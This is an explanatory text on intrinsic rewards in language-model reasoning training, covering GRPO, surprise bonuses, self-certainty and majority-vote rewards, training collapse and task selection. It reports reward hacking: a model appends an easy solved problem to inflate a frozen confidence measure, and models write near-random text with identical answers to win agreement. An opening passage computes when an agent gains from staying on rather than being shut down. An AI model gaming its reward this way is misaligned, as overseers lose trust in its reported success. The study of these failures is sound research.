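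With a setpoint, whether an agent benefits from being shut down can depend on its current state. Under the homeostatic reward formula, the agent that was three meals short of its setpoint could earn a return of 8.51 by eating, but permanent shutdown gives a return of 0, so it loses by being switched off while hungry. Once it is full, every further cycle of hunger and eating is a net loss, so it would do slightly better if it were switched off. This is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result. The heating agent could have the opposite incentive, to stay on, if its score kept counting the room's temperature after shutdown, because the room would get cold without it.

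## Intrinsic rewards in language-model training

A program can settle whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, and problems with checkable answers have become central to training language models to reason. Researchers have added intrinsic rewards to this training to make models explore more, and some have tried to train models without the checker.

### Training with a checker

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The episode ends when the model stops writing. A checker then compares the final answer with the known correct answer and gives, for example, 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. This reward is also the completion signal, because the model receives it only once, and only for solving the problem.

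In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common learning method, the model answers each problem several times, and the program scores each answer against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / spread of rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and the problem has no further effect.

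This process tends to narrow the range of answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, solving it five times with algebra and once by drawing a graph, and failing twice. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces algebra five times as often, so the graph becomes rarer. Researchers track this through entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. According to *STARE* (2026), the answers within a group also become alike, which limits how long training can continue. Making the model pick unlikely tokens more often only delays this narrowing.

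*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) cites evidence that such training mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. The training can even reduce the number of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. The paper also warns that entropy is a poor measure of useful exploration, because entropy can fall whether the model is dropping mistakes, rewordings or different methods. In its tests, the most accurate models weren't consistently those with the highest or lowest entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy.

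### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count bonus in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). They converted each response into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most responses landed in the same few cells, so the counts couldn't be used to distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

They then rewarded responses that the model itself was unlikely to write. The bonus B is the average of −log p over the response, where p is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. The total reward is

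r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the checker's reward, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that changes during training. Suppose a correct answer gives 1, a wrong one gives −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1. Correct answers receive between 1 and 1.33, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67. Confident mistakes receive the lowest reward and unusual correct answers the highest, but no wrong answer can receive more than a correct one. The model can't increase the bonus by padding its answer, because the bonus is averaged over tokens and added only once.

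Their second bonus is for methods that use a critic, a network that estimates the value of a partial response. They trained several critics on different samples of the same data and rewarded the model where the critics disagreed. This bonus fell steadily during training, as a count bonus would.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems known as DAPO-17k. They tested it on four maths benchmarks:

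| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 48.2 |
| Surprise bonus, constant weight | 48.2 |
| Surprise bonus, weight falling in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Surprise bonus, weight falling along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Surprise bonus, weight cut abruptly | 50.6 |
| Critic-based method (PPO), no bonus | 46.5 |
| PPO, bonus for disagreement among 16 critics | 48.6 |

The best version gained 2.4 points over GRPO alone. It gained 2.5 points, or less than one problem, on each of two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. The chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, as expected if the model had kept using more methods. However, Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on these same benchmarks, so the best version's margin may be partly luck.

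A constant bonus brought no average gain, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating instead of settling. One possible reason is that GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, but four earn 1.1 and the other four, which have more surprising wording, earn 1.2. GRPO turns these rewards into scores of −1 and 1, however small the bonus is, so training still pushes the model towards unusual wording. Gradually reducing the bonus's weight therefore doesn't weaken this push on solved problems, but removing the bonus ends it. Dai and colleagues instead say the abrupt cut succeeds because it keeps exploration strong for longer early in training.

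Under GRPO alone, the model was initially more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap vanished during training. Adding the surprise bonus preserved it. The next family of rewards depends on this gap because it uses confidence as a guide to correctness.

### Confidence in place of the checker

Known answers are expensive to collect, and for some problems nobody has them. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, therefore replaced the checker in GRPO with the model's own confidence. Their method, INTUITOR, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

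self-certainty = average of −log(|V| × p)

|V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the average covers every token the model could have written at every position. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50 and 50 per cent give 0, 90 and 10 give 0.51, and 99 and 1 give 1.61. The formula has no term for the right answer.

INTUITOR still worked surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. INTUITOR raised the model's accuracy on a MATH test from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, while training with true answers raised it to 63.6. On a programming benchmark that neither method had trained on, INTUITOR raised accuracy from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training with true answers lowered it to 8.5.

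Part of the early gain comes from learning to answer in a usable form. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B initially wrote repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2 per cent on school-level maths problems, but it scored 71.1 per cent after training with INTUITOR. It probably didn't learn that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have had much of the ability.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a version in which a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the measured confidence while accuracy collapsed. They found no such exploitation when the measure changed along with the model, and concluded that updating the measure prevented the exploitation. Later studies reported problems even when the measure was updated.

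### Agreement in place of the checker

Another substitute is a majority vote among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and gave 1 point to every answer that matched the most common one. On MATH and past AIME problems, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its accuracy before training and about the same as when it was trained with true answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with true answers, then collapsed even as the reward jumped.

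By that stage the model was writing almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy, since identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives another example, in which Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so it received full reward both times.

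Stopping training at the peak avoids the collapse, but Shafayat and colleagues suggest finding the peak with a small set of problems with known answers, which reintroduces an external check. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models trained on MATH. Its remedy is to compare answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version, and accuracy stayed stable in the paper's tests.

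### Why self-rewarded training collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training with majority voting matched or beat training with true answers early on, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the training settings mostly changed when this happened. Even with the most stable settings tested, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

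The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, a full round of training changes it to

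p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent, whether or not it is right. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. When they trained the model on 25 problems separately, using a low-entropy reward, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22 it only became more confident.

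Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, though. The proof assumes that the most common answer to each problem never changes. If 60 per cent of those answers were right at the start, sharpening alone would leave accuracy at 60 per cent, not near zero. For a model to answer 0 to everything, training on some problems has to change its answers to others.

Their experiments with smaller training sets support this. With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. Training on 32 problems also changed the model's output probabilities only about half as much as training on 512. In one test, the majority answer was wrong for almost all of the 32 problems, but the model improved on other benchmarks. Those gains can't have come from learning correct answers, so majority voting may be fairly safe for brief training on a small set, even when most of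 the majority answers are wrong.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, found the same divergence with INTUITOR. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. Their alternative, SIF, compares the most confident parts of two responses with each other, then the next most confident parts, and so on. A response earns 1 point if it wins enough of these comparisons against at least three quarters of the others. These are average accuracies on 12 maths and science benchmarks, in per cent:

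| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| INTUITOR, at its best | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote, at its best | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF, at the end | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO with true answers, at its best | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF beat training with true answers on both Qwen models, which is surprising enough to need replication. It also declined less toward the end of training. But its reward is based only on confidence, so a longer run could still collapse.

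Researchers disagree about which models benefit. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that confidence rewards help base models but tend to harm models further trained to follow instructions. It attributes this to the instruction-trained models' lower entropy. He and colleagues found that models with further training started with lower entropy and lasted longer before collapsing. Both findings could hold, since the first concerns accuracy gains and the second concerns time to collapse. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without labels works.

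He et al. used this collapse to test how much a model would gain from ordinary training with true answers. They trained seven models by majority vote, with settings chosen to make them fail quickly, and the models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training. The test used less than a fifth as much generated text as that training. He et al. say the test needs no known answers, but they define collapse by how often the votes match the true rewards, which can't be measured without known answers.

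### Solved without stopping, stopped without solving

The GRPO formula shows how the failures of voting and novelty bonuses differ. The table gives the direction in which each reward pushes a model after eight attempts at one problem, assuming that wrong answers get −1 from the checker and that the novelty bonus stays below its cap:

| Eight attempts | Checker | Majority vote | Checker plus novelty bonus |
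|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, six with the same wrong answer | Towards the right answer | Towards the wrong answer | Towards the right answer |
| All with the same wrong answer | No push | No push | Towards less likely responses |
| All right | No push | No push | Towards less likely responses |

A reward based on voting reaches its satiation point when all the model's answers agree, even if they are wrong. Every score is then zero, so the reward does nothing to correct them. The novelty bonus has the opposite problem, because it continues even after every attempt succeeds. It does help when every attempt fails, since it keeps the model trying other approaches.

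Self-certainty has both faults, since the model can raise it without solving the problem and it has no maximum. In the two-token example, raising one token's probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases self-certainty from 1.61 to 2.76, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches 100 per cent.

A model can sometimes judge its own answers without relying on confidence or agreement. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with only arithmetic. They asked the model to verify each of its solutions and rewarded it according to its verdicts. The verdicts became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles it solved kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two wordings of the verification request, while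 a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

### Choosing tasks by learning progress

An intrinsic reward can also determine what a model practises, while a checker still determines whether it succeeded. For example, Gaven and colleagues' MAGELLAN selects goals by predicted learning progress in the text world Little-Zoo. Their experiments used Flan-T5, with only 248 million parameters.

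Choosing goals well is important in Little-Zoo because most are impossible. In a set of 25,000, about 80 per cent cannot be achieved, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants that its prey eats. Only 0.1 per cent involve growing a carnivore, the hardest task, so an agent that picked goals at random would attempt one about once in 1,000 episodes.

Within 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category of possible goals. Neither random choice nor a method that measured progress separately for each goal did so. A method that used experts' groupings of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. Both methods choose some goals at random, but the expert method first picks one of five groups at random, and all the impossible goals are in a single group. About a fifth of its random choices are therefore of impossible goals, compared with about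 four fifths of MAGELLAN's.

MAGELLAN could also predict the agent's success rate on goals the agent had never practised. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the expert groupings. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals while the agent was still improving at growing carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept practising them. When they replaced the goals while the agent was making no progress on any of them, MAGELLAN's predictions gave no advantage, and the expert method was quicker to find new goals to learn. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising these results to open-ended learning in the real world.

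In other systems, one model writes problems for another to solve. CPMobius (He et al., 2026) rewards the problem writer for changes in the solver's performance, which is similar to rewarding learning progress. R-Zero (2025) rewards the writer for problems on which the solver is about 50 per cent confident, but a badly posed problem or a question about a coin toss could also meet that target. R-Zero also trains the solver on answers chosen by majority vote, so a mistake that most of the answers share can earn full reward.
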